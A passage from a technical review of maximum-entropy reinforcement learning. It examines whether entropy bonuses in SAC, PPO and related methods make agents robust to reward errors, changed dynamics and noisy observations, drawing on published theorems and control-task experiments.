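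Tasks that need precision at many steps are more vulnerable. If a fraction f of the actions works at each of k steps, and every action is equally poor on the alternative route, the margin is alpha k log(1/f). With f = 0.1, k = 50 and alpha = 0.2, the agent may give up as much as 23 units of reward. The same threshold applies to an exploit that requires a long sequence of exact actions.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that one can build such traps into any task with continuous actions. After a chosen state, they insert intermediate states, each with two intervals of actions. One interval leads back to the original task, and the other ends the episode with a poor reward. By adjusting the widths of the intervals and the final reward, they can give each intermediate state any soft value. They can therefore make the MaxEnt policy at the chosen state any distribution over actions without changing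 the policy with the highest expected reward. If they do this at every state, the MaxEnt policy can become as bad as the worst policy for the original task.

This construction rules out any general guarantee that a MaxEnt agent will come close to the best reward. It doesn't show how often such traps occur, because it fits the trap to the temperature. At alpha = 0.2, lowering a soft value by 10 just by narrowing the good interval would require making the interval e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, times narrower. Realistic tasks would have to spread the required precision over many steps.

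### Vehicles, quadrotors and a possible remedy

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC and PPO on six simulated control tasks. SAC did worse on three: steering a wheeled vehicle along a curve at high speed, flying a quadrotor along a straight path, and controlling a small four-legged robot. SAC quickly learned to fly the quadrotor when it controlled only the total thrust and the pitch, but it always failed when it had to set the speeds of all four rotors. PPO could learn this version.

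To find the cause, they trained a second value function alongside SAC's, on the same recorded experience but without future entropy. They compared the two at moments when the machine was about to leave its path. For the vehicle, the values without entropy were high only in a small region of actions that braked and steered back towards the track, whereas SAC's soft values favoured an action that took the vehicle further away. SAC's data therefore contained enough information to identify a better action, which suggests that poor exploration was not the whole problem.

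On the other three tasks, SAC did better than PPO. In one, a wall stands between the agent and its goal, and the agent can get round it in a single step. PPO settled on moving straight towards the wall, and the randomness of its actions shrank before it found the way round. The entropy bonus kept SAC trying other actions. This helps during learning and is separate from any robustness of the finished policy.

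The proposed remedy, SAC-AdaEnt, keeps both value functions. For each state, it samples actions from the current policy and compares the two sets of values. If they differ too much, it uses the plain values to update the policy. The next table gives mean scores and standard deviations (higher scores are better).

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, alpha = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
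| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The improvement on the quadrotor is clear, but the vehicle scores overlap a good deal. Zhang and colleagues present PPO's scores only as curves but report that SAC with an automatic temperature still did not overtake PPO on the tasks where SAC had failed. They don't propose SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two value functions reliably is unrealistic with many action dimensions.

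Automatic tuning doesn't solve the problem because it doesn't treat critical states differently. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes the usual method as holding the policy's entropy near one preset target in all situations. The default target is minus the number of action dimensions, or −4 nats for four rotors. A target that suits ordinary flight may be too high when only a narrow range of rotor speeds will save the quadrotor.

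*Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a different bonus for PPO, the product of the policy's entropy and its distance from the uniform distribution, which is zero for both deterministic and uniform policies. The method performed about equally well in experiments across several orders of magnitude of the bonus's weight. An agent that added up this bonus over an episode would gain nothing from choosing evenly in a state where every action is equally bad. It would also gain nothing from choosing evenly in an open field where every action is equally safe, so the change might remove the protection that Massiani and colleagues found.

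### Even coverage of states

An agent can choose its actions quite randomly and still follow a single route. Ashlag and colleagues therefore study a bonus for *state entropy*, which is the entropy of d(s), the share of time the agent spends in each state s.

Suppose two routes pass through ten separate states each, and the second gives 1 less total reward. With an action-entropy bonus at alpha = 0.2, the agent takes the second route 0.7% of the time, because randomizing at the fork adds at most 0.693 nats of entropy, once per episode. Splitting visits evenly between the routes also raises state entropy by 0.693 nats, but a state-entropy bonus is added to the average reward per step, so over ten steps it counts ten times as much. With this bonus at alpha = 0.2, the agent takes the second route 38% of the time. An action-entropy agent would match this at alpha = 2, but it would then also act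 far more randomly at all other steps.

The corresponding adversaries differ in the same way. An action-entropy bonus matches an adversary whose cuts depend on the action probabilities in each state. Against a state-entropy bonus, the adversary instead responds to where the agent spends its time. Ashlag and colleagues prove that, with S states and average rewards per step,

min over r~ of E[r~] = E[r] + alpha ( H(d) − log S ) − epsilon,

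where the adversary may choose any reward function for which

alpha log( average over s of exp( Delta_pi(s)/alpha ) ) ≤ epsilon.

Delta_pi(s) is the overestimate in state s, averaged over the policy's actions there, and the average over s gives every state equal weight. The theorem is exact and includes the −epsilon term that Eysenbach and Levine left out. One worst-case reward function cuts every reward in state s by alpha log(S d(s)) + epsilon, so the largest cuts fall on the states that the agent visits most. (The formula printed in the paper omits alpha log S.)

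If epsilon is zero and the world has 100 states, an agent that divides its time evenly among ten of them is guaranteed its average training reward minus 2.30 alpha. If it divides its time evenly among twenty, the amount subtracted falls to 1.61 alpha.

A positive budget also lets the adversary cut the reward in one state without raising it anywhere else, and the temperature determines by how much. With 100 states and epsilon = 0.1, the largest isolated cut is close to 0.1 at very low temperatures, 2.44 at alpha = 1, and close to 10 at very high temperatures. Ashlag and colleagues prove that, in general, the budget limits the cut in each state separately at very low temperatures, but limits only the average over all states at very high temperatures.

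### What entropy cannot guarantee

For changed dynamics, Ashlag and colleagues prove only a lower bound, which uses the logarithm of the reward, as Eysenbach and Levine's does. Adding an action-entropy bonus at the same temperature leaves the robust set unchanged but weakens the bound. They don't conclude that action entropy does harm, because they don't claim that the bound is tight. The bound also doesn't show that state entropy helps, because stopping the proof early, as with the 2021 theorem, gives a bound with no entropy term that is at least as good for every policy.

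They also prove that no entropy bonus can exactly account for the worst case over a set of changed dynamics for every reward function. If every state and action has the same reward, changing the dynamics cannot affect what the agent earns, so the correct adjustment is zero. An entropy bonus depends only on the policy and the training dynamics, so it would have to be zero for all other rewards too. A regulariser that captures errors in the dynamics exactly must therefore depend on the reward, as the penalties of Derman and colleagues do through the value function. The result does not rule out useful lower bounds or benefits from entropy in particular tasks.

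Entropy can also expose an agent to rare disasters. Suppose one action always returns 10, and another returns slightly less on average, with a 1% chance of losing 990. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the first action. An entropy-regularised agent takes each action about half the time, so it suffers the disaster in about one episode in 200. Ashlag and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that either type of entropy bonus can worsen the average of the worst outcomes by any amount. But if the risky action had the slightly higher average, the agent without an entropy bonus would take it every time and suffer the disaster about twice as often as the entropy-regularised agent.

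### Tests with blocked routes

Ashlag and colleagues trained agents on an empty 8-by-8 grid, with the start and goal in opposite corners, and then changed the grid. For each type of entropy, they used the largest bonus that reduced performance in the original grid by less than 5%, and repeated the training 25 times. The "state entropy" agents also received an action-entropy bonus, because training was unstable without it.

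When a long wall blocked part of the grid, the state-entropy agents reached the goal much more often than agents with only action entropy or no bonus. With seven single obstacles placed at random, both kinds of entropy helped, and action entropy alone did slightly better. With the goal in a new place, action entropy helped somewhat and state entropy helped more. State entropy also gave the best results in a separate task, where a robot arm had to push a puck to a target with a barrier across the usual path.

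These results match the intuition about local and global disturbances, but the dynamics theorem doesn't explain them. As with the blocked corridor, the theorem's measure of change is infinite because the agent can no longer reach the cells that the wall occupies. The comparison may also understate what action entropy can do. The agents used A2C and PPO, which usually apply the entropy bonus only when updating the policy in states already visited. Unlike a SAC agent, an agent trained this way doesn't account for entropy at later steps, so the bonus gives it no reason to prefer the field to the ledge.

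To separate the effects of the two bonuses, Ashlag and colleagues continued training an agent for two million steps with state entropy as the only bonus. Its actions became much less random, but it still performed almost as well in the changed environment. Most of its robustness therefore seems to have come from using several routes.

State entropy is harder to use in practice because the agent has to estimate it from complete episodes. The estimation error shrinks with the number of episodes n at a rate of n^(−1/D) for states with D dimensions, compared with n^(−1/2) for action entropy. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten. The researchers avoided this problem in the puck task by measuring only the puck's horizontal position. Choosing what to measure requires some idea of which kind of variety will be useful.

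The bonus can have the opposite effect if each estimate uses too few episodes. If the agent measures coverage within a single episode, it can do best by always following the same long, winding route through as many states as possible. In the puck task, estimates from four episodes gave no clear advantage over action entropy. Performance in the original environment hardly changed, so a designer would have to test the agent in a changed environment to notice the problem.

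### When keeping options open prevents failure

In both the cliff and quadrotor examples, an agent with an action-entropy bonus avoids a narrow route when the route's extra reward is less than alpha times the entropy the agent would lose by taking it. This helps near the cliff, because a wider route also reaches the target with only slightly less reward. The quadrotor has no wider route that succeeds, so avoiding the narrow one means failing the task. The hopper that stands still is an intermediate case, since it stays safe but does nothing useful.

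A designer can shift this balance by penalizing failure more heavily. In the example of Zhang and colleagues, lowering the reward in the bad state from −1 to −1.31 is enough to give the good state the higher soft value. Ending the episode at failure can have a similar effect when actions are discrete, since the agent then loses all later entropy bonuses. With continuous actions, ending the episode may have the opposite effect. A policy confined to an interval of length 0.2 has an entropy of at most −1.61 nats, so each further step of precise control lowers the MaxEnt objective by at least 1.61 alpha, and an early crash stops these losses.

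Neither adjustment helps if the designer has overlooked a kind of failure. Suppose the reward penalizes the household robot for falling downstairs but not for breaking glasses. In a room full of glasses, every careless movement counts as acceptable, and the entropy bonus gives the robot no reason to avoid the glasses.

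## Experiments on trained agents

The theorems concern the worst change within a set, but most experiments use a change that the researchers chose. They train agents in one simulated environment, alter it and compare the scores. Only two of the seven tests that Eysenbach and Levine ran to support their theorems used the worst change for each agent.

### Changed masses

The first test compares MaxEnt RL with two methods designed for robustness, PR-MDP and NR-MDP, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2019. These methods train the agent against a second player that interferes with it. The agents learned to control three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and then faced heavier or lighter versions. Eysenbach and Levine trained each agent five times and averaged its score over 30 test episodes. With a large temperature, MaxEnt RL did at least as well as the two robust methods,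 and it is simpler because it needs no second player.

The choice of algorithm could also explain the results, because the MaxEnt agents used SAC while the robust methods used DDPG, which is older. To test this, Eysenbach and Levine widened the robust methods' neural networks to match those of the MaxEnt agent, added a second value network so that the agent could use the lower of two estimates, and raised the exploration noise from 0.2 to 1.0. None of these changes made a large difference overall, although PR-MDP with wider networks became the best method for heavy versions of Hopper. The second value network generally lowered the scores. Eysenbach and Levine suspect that it weakened the adversary, which learned from the same pessimistic estimates.

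These checks make it less likely that MaxEnt RL did well only because it used a newer algorithm. But each check tests only one upgrade, and changes the competing methods rather than the MaxEnt agent. Eysenbach and Levine also ran the same MaxEnt algorithm at a low temperature, which is a more direct check. They conclude from their analysis and experiments that only relatively large temperatures make an agent robust.

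### New obstacles and moved targets

In the pusher task, a robot arm pushes a puck to a goal. After training the agents on an empty table, Eysenbach and Levine placed three 3-centimetre-wide blocks across the middle of the direct route. The MaxEnt agent, trained with a temperature (alpha) of 0.01, had learned many routes and often avoided the blocks, while the standard agent always took the same route and almost always hit them. The main text names the standard algorithm as TD3, but the appendix describes it as the same SAC code with a temperature of 0.00001. If the appendix is right, the entropy bonus was the only difference between the agents.

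As with the two corridors, an agent that always takes the same route fails only if the blocks are on that route. If the blocks were equally likely to be on any of three routes, this agent would succeed two times in three, as often as one that chose among the routes at random. A test with blocks on the direct route is therefore close to the worst case for the standard agent.

In another task, a robot had to press a button. The main text describes moving the box that held the button, but according to the appendix, the researchers changed the robot's observations so that the button appeared to be somewhere else. The MaxEnt agent, trained at alpha = 10, coped better with this than the standard agent. However, neither theorem covers errors in the robot's observations.

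Eysenbach and Levine also shifted the puck in a random direction 20 steps into an episode and compared agents trained at several temperatures. All the agents did well without the shift, but only the one trained at the highest temperature coped with large shifts. They take this as support for the theory that the temperature determines the size of the robust set. A simpler explanation is that an agent that acts more randomly pushes the puck into more positions during training and so learns what to do from each of them.

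In a two-dimensional navigation task, a MaxEnt agent had to pass between penalized regions early in the episode and then cross open space. It acted precisely at first and more randomly later, rather than simply adding noise to a fixed route. When the researchers added an L-shaped obstacle, the agent often found a way round. A standard agent with random noise added to its actions could also get round the obstacle, but only by entering the penalized regions.

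The peg task, in which a robot learns to put a peg in a hole, comes closest to the worst-case problem in the theorems. Once the agents were trained, the CMA-ES algorithm searched for the hole position that was worst for each one.

| Size of the shift | Standard agent | MaxEnt agent |
|---|---|---|
| Small | close to 100% success | close to 100% success |
| 1.5 or 2 cm | fails | still solves the task |
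| Larger | fails | fails |

This is stronger evidence than the pusher test because the search treats both agents alike, but it covers only one kind of change in one task.

Eysenbach and Levine did not show that any of these obstacles or shifts belongs to the robust set of Theorem 4.2, and they do not describe training these agents on the pessimistic reward that the theorem requires. The theorem's assumptions also fail in a deterministic simulator with continuous states, such as the one used for the pusher and the running robots. The tests therefore support the roboticists' older conjecture that entropy bonuses make agents more robust, but they don't test the theorem's guarantee.

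### The worst-case reward test

Eysenbach and Levine tested the reward theorem on four standard control tasks. They compared SAC at alpha = 0.2 with SVG-0, a standard method that also uses random actions, and with fictitious play against an adversary that chooses the reward. They gave each agent its own worst-case reward,

r~(s,a) = r(s,a) − log pi(a|s).

SAC and the standard method did well on the original reward, but only SAC did well on this one.

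The worst-case score is therefore the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, which is the MaxEnt objective at alpha = 1. SAC trains on almost the same quantity, but weights entropy by 0.2 instead of 1. The standard method ignores entropy.

To see how much entropy can affect the score, suppose two agents each send six motor commands per step and earn a reward of 5. Both draw each command from a normal distribution, but one agent's standard deviations are ten times as large. Its entropy is higher by 6 log 10, or 13.8 nats, so its worst-case score is 13.8 higher on every step although it earns no more reward. If entropy were weighted by 0.2, as in training, the gap would be 2.8.

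The test confirms that SAC can optimise the MaxEnt objective in practice, and that training an agent only on reward doesn't also optimise it. But we learn little from it about mistakes that a designer might make. A more informative test would score every agent on the same set of plausible true rewards.

### Training on a shifted reward

*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to such a test. The researchers trained agents on a wrong reward and scored them on the original one. Whenever the original reward for a step was zero or negative, they added a random amount, about 3 on average. For the running and walking robots, this rewarded standing still or moving backwards.

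The experiments used PPO with either an entropy bonus or a KL penalty relative to the uniform policy. The table gives mean scores over five training runs, all computed with the original reward.

| Robot | Entropy bonus, correct reward | Entropy bonus, shifted reward | KL penalty, correct reward | KL penalty, shifted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,905 | 1,187 | 2,882 | 1,519 |
| Walker2d | 2,862 | −260 | 2,677 | 525 |
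| HalfCheetah | 1,387 | −314 | 1,583 | −129 |
| Humanoid | 463 | 379 | 373 | 326 |

Neither regulariser protected Walker2d or HalfCheetah from this error. A HalfCheetah agent that scores 1,387 in a 1,000-step episode receives about 1.4 per step, while one that stands still receives almost 3, even though its original reward is just below zero. Any agent that maximises the shifted reward well will therefore do badly on the original one.

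The reward guarantee doesn't cover this error because the shifted reward overrates some actions and underrates none, which puts the true reward outside the KL-based robust set at every temperature. The error is also far too large for the temperatures used. Liu and colleagues write the entropy objective with a weight of 1, but the entropy coefficients they list are 0.001 to 0.01. At 0.01, an overestimate that affects half of the actions must be below 0.007, even if the proxy underrates the other half. The shift of 3 is more than 400 times this limit.

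The KL runs let us compare temperatures indirectly. When the reference policy is uniform, a KL penalty equals an entropy bonus minus a constant. The KL weights of 0.1 and 0.2 are 10 to 200 times the entropy coefficients for the same robots. With the shifted reward, the KL agents scored higher on three of the four robots. This fits the idea that a higher temperature gives more protection, but the researchers did not design the experiment to test it. The constant also matters for robots whose episodes end when they fall.

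Liu and colleagues propose removing part of the reward before training. Adding gamma · Phi(s') − Phi(s) to the reward, for any function Phi of the state, changes every policy's return by the same amount. Robust sets therefore contain many different reward functions that rank all policies identically. Liu and colleagues train a network to find a term of this form, then subtract it from the reward. Training with the shifted reward and an entropy bonus raised the score from 1,187 to 2,288 on Hopper, but only from −314 to −138 on HalfCheetah.

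An exact solver would find the same policy with or without the subtraction, because the subtraction changes every policy's regularised value by the same constant. The improvement must therefore come from easier training rather than from a stronger guarantee. Under the correct reward, the subtraction raised the scores of the entropy agents by 9% to 38% on eight tasks. These comparisons are between regularised agents, so they don't show how much the entropy bonus contributed.

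### Ordinary SAC against explicitly robust methods

Other researchers have used SAC as the baseline that a robust method should beat. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, kept its entropy bonus and added an adversary that can change the dynamics within a fixed KL limit delta for each state and action. Training then replaces the expected value of the next state with

max over lambda of { −lambda log E_p[ exp(−V(s')/lambda) ] − lambda · delta }.

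This is the exponential average from the section on dynamics, with lambda chosen to match the fixed limit. One network learns lambda for each state and action, and another learns from recorded data to generate possible next states.

The robust version of SAC and ordinary SAC both trained on recordings from the normal environment. In a lunar landing task with engine power changed by 20%, the robust version scored 240, while ordinary SAC and all the other methods scored below 180. When a pendulum was made 20% longer or shorter, the robust version scored 35% higher than SAC. The gap was smaller on HalfCheetah with changed joint damping, where the robust version scored above 6,300 and SAC fell below 5,950. The robust version took about twice as long to train, for example 36 minutes instead of 16 on the landing task.

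The paper's headline result is a score 9.8 times as high as SAC's on the landing task with engine power reduced by 30%. Such ratios depend on where zero is on the reward scale. Scores of 98 and 10 have a ratio of 9.8, but adding 200 points to every episode's score would reduce the ratio to 1.4. The differences in score are more informative because the added points wouldn't change them. Both agents had an entropy bonus, so the differences show that more protection against changed dynamics is possible than the bonus alone provides.

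*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an earlier algorithm, also called DR-SAC, that deals with errors in the agent's value estimates and leaves the environment unchanged. On two simulated robots, its average return was similar to SAC's, but the standard deviation of the return was 76% to 78% lower. The averages are uncertain, with a margin of 89 percentage points on Hopper, but the result suggests that the return of an agent with an entropy bonus can vary a great deal between episodes even when the environment stays the same.

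*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation* (2022) describes SAC as the state of the art in robust control, citing Eysenbach and Levine's paper. It runs a test similar to theirs, changing the masses in Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Its method maximises the mean return minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the paper reports that some multiple makes the agents more robust to the changes. A designer who doesn't know how the mass will change would find it hard to pick that multiple in advance.

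Choosing a budget for an explicit adversary is no easier. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests agents with corrupted actions, noisy observations and changed physical parameters. It finds a clear trade-off, when training against a fixed budget, between performance in the normal environment and in disturbed ones. On Walker2d with an action corruption level of 0.5, PPO agents trained with a fixed budget scored 101, and those whose budget changed during training scored 282. The paper also suggests that worst-case disturbances help an agent explore, a benefit people usually credit to entropy.

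In nearly all of these comparisons, the researchers were testing their own method, so they had more reason to tune it carefully than to tune SAC. Eysenbach and Levine likewise had more reason to find a good temperature for MaxEnt RL than to find good settings for the methods they compared it with.

### Noisy observations

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, varied the entropy bonus while keeping the algorithm the same. They trained PPO agents to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. For each system, they trained ten agents at each of five entropy levels, including zero. The agents received exact observations in training and noisy ones in the test.

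On the Lorenz system, agents trained with a larger entropy bonus generally lost less performance when the observations became noisy. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, this held only up to an intermediate bonus, and agents trained with the largest bonus were less robust than those trained with an intermediate one.

The measure of robustness is the increase in cost due to noise, divided by the cost without noise. It can favour an agent that does badly even without noise. If noise raises one agent's cost from 100 to 130 and another's from 200 to 240, the second has the smaller relative increase (20% against 30%), but its cost is higher both with and without noise.

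The entropy bonus fell to zero a quarter of the way through training, so all the agents spent the remaining three quarters maximising the same objective. Some agents were still more robust than others, and this can't be because their final policies were optimal for a regularised objective. The early randomness must have led training to a different kind of solution.

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues looked for signs of this in the trained networks by multiplying the norms (sizes) of the weight matrices in each network's layers. The product limits how much the network's output can change when its input changes. For example, if the product is 12, a change of 0.01 in the observation can change the average action by at most about 0.12. The product tended to be lower for the more robust agents and rose again at the highest entropy level on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system. This suggests that entropy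 early in training can produce smoother policies, although the evidence is a correlation across two systems.

They also measured the Fisher information, which describes how sharply the action probabilities change when the network's weights change. Less robust agents tended to have high values more often. But for the bell-curve policies in this experiment, the measure is inversely proportional to the variance of the actions. Doubling the standard deviation cuts it to a quarter even if the average action stays the same, so a low value may only mean that the policy is more random.

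### Deliberate attacks on observations

Random noise is a milder test than an attacker who chooses the false readings, so an agent that does well with noise may still be easy to attack. Suppose an agent receives 100 readings, and noise changes each by about 0.1. The total size of the change, the square root of the sum of squares, is about 1, but the noise typically amounts to only 0.1 in the direction that affects the agent's action most. An attacker allowed the same total size can put all of it in that direction and have ten times the effect, as long as the action responds roughly in proportion.

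The reward and dynamics theorems don't help with false readings, because these change the agent's behaviour rather than its reward or environment. In state s, the agent draws its action from the policy for some other state s'. The reward guarantee still applies to the resulting behaviour, but that behaviour's regularised value may be much lower than the value measured in training.

Random actions don't cancel the effect of a false reading either. If the reading shifts the average steering command by 0.1, that error remains however widely the agent spreads its commands around the average. Entropy can help indirectly, by leading to a smoother policy or keeping the agent in states where a steering error does little harm, but this depends on the task and the training run.

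### Temperatures in practice

The temperatures in published experiments allow only small errors in the reward. In the pusher task, alpha was 0.01 and the arm had seven motor commands. Suppose the proxy overrates actions only when every command lies in a particular tenth of its range. These actions make up one ten-millionth of the action space. With a uniform reference policy, the overestimate must be below

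0.01 · log(10,000,000) = 0.16,

and the proxy must underrate other actions to make up for it. For the button task, where alpha was 10, the limit for the same share of actions is 161. Whether the second agent has better protection depends on the scale of the rewards in the two tasks.

Many implementations, including those of Cui and colleagues and the 2022 paper on risk-averse learning, automatically tune alpha to keep the policy's entropy near a target. Eysenbach and Levine note that such a target puts a lower bound on the size of the robust set for changed dynamics. But robustness to errors in the reward depends on alpha, which the target alone does not determine.

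A single decision shows why. Let the reward be −k(a − c)², so that k controls how steeply it falls on either side of the best action c. The MaxEnt policy is then a bell curve with variance alpha/(2k). If the target is −1 nat, the usual default for one motor command, the program has to choose

alpha = k / (pi · e³) = 0.016k,

where pi is the constant 3.14. The standard deviation of the action is 0.089 for every k. But alpha is 0.016 when k = 1 and 1.6 when k = 100, so the second agent tolerates errors 100 times as large. The steepness of the reward determines this difference, which has nothing to do with how unsure the designer is about the reward.

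A designer can avoid part of this problem because the KL-based reward guarantee holds for any policy at any temperature, not just the one used in training. After training, they can choose an alpha large enough to cover the errors they care about, then subtract from the policy's reward alpha times its KL divergence from the uniform policy. Suppose an agent collects a reward of 1,000 in 1,000 steps, with a divergence of 3 nats per step. Its guaranteed reward is 970 at alpha = 0.01, 400 at alpha = 0.2 and −2,000 at alpha = 1. The training temperature still matters because training maximizes the guarantee at that alpha.

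### Acting on the mean

Developers often train a stochastic policy and then switch off the randomness, so that the agent always takes the average action. This usually raises the score in the original environment, but the resulting policy has a different guarantee. In the two-lever example with alpha = 1, always pulling the better lever lowers the guaranteed reward from 1.620 to 1.307.

With continuous actions, a policy that always takes a single action has no guarantee, because its KL divergence from a continuous reference policy is infinite. In the example with k = 100, suppose the action ranges from −1 to 1 and the best action is near the middle. The random policy has an expected reward of −0.79 and a guaranteed reward of −3.5. The mean action has the highest possible proxy reward, 0, but no lower limit on its true reward.

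This is because the robust set allows large errors in very small regions. It can include an overestimate of 10 across a range of actions 0.001 wide, provided the proxy underestimates the reward for all other actions by 0.51. The random agent acts in that region about 0.4% of the time and loses 0.04 on average, but the higher rewards elsewhere outweigh this loss. If the region contains the mean action, the deterministic agent loses 10 every time. Errors this narrow are probably rare in a reward for moving a robot arm, where small differences in force hardly matter, but they are easier to imagine when the reward comes from a neural network.

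Switching off the randomness would also affect the obstacle tests. Eysenbach and Levine started every episode of the pusher test from the same position, and the simulator is deterministic. An agent that always took the mean action would therefore have followed the same route in all 100 episodes, hitting the blocks either every time or never. The pendulum and hopper agents of Massiani and colleagues resisted disturbances without acting randomly, but the reward guarantee does not measure this kind of robustness.
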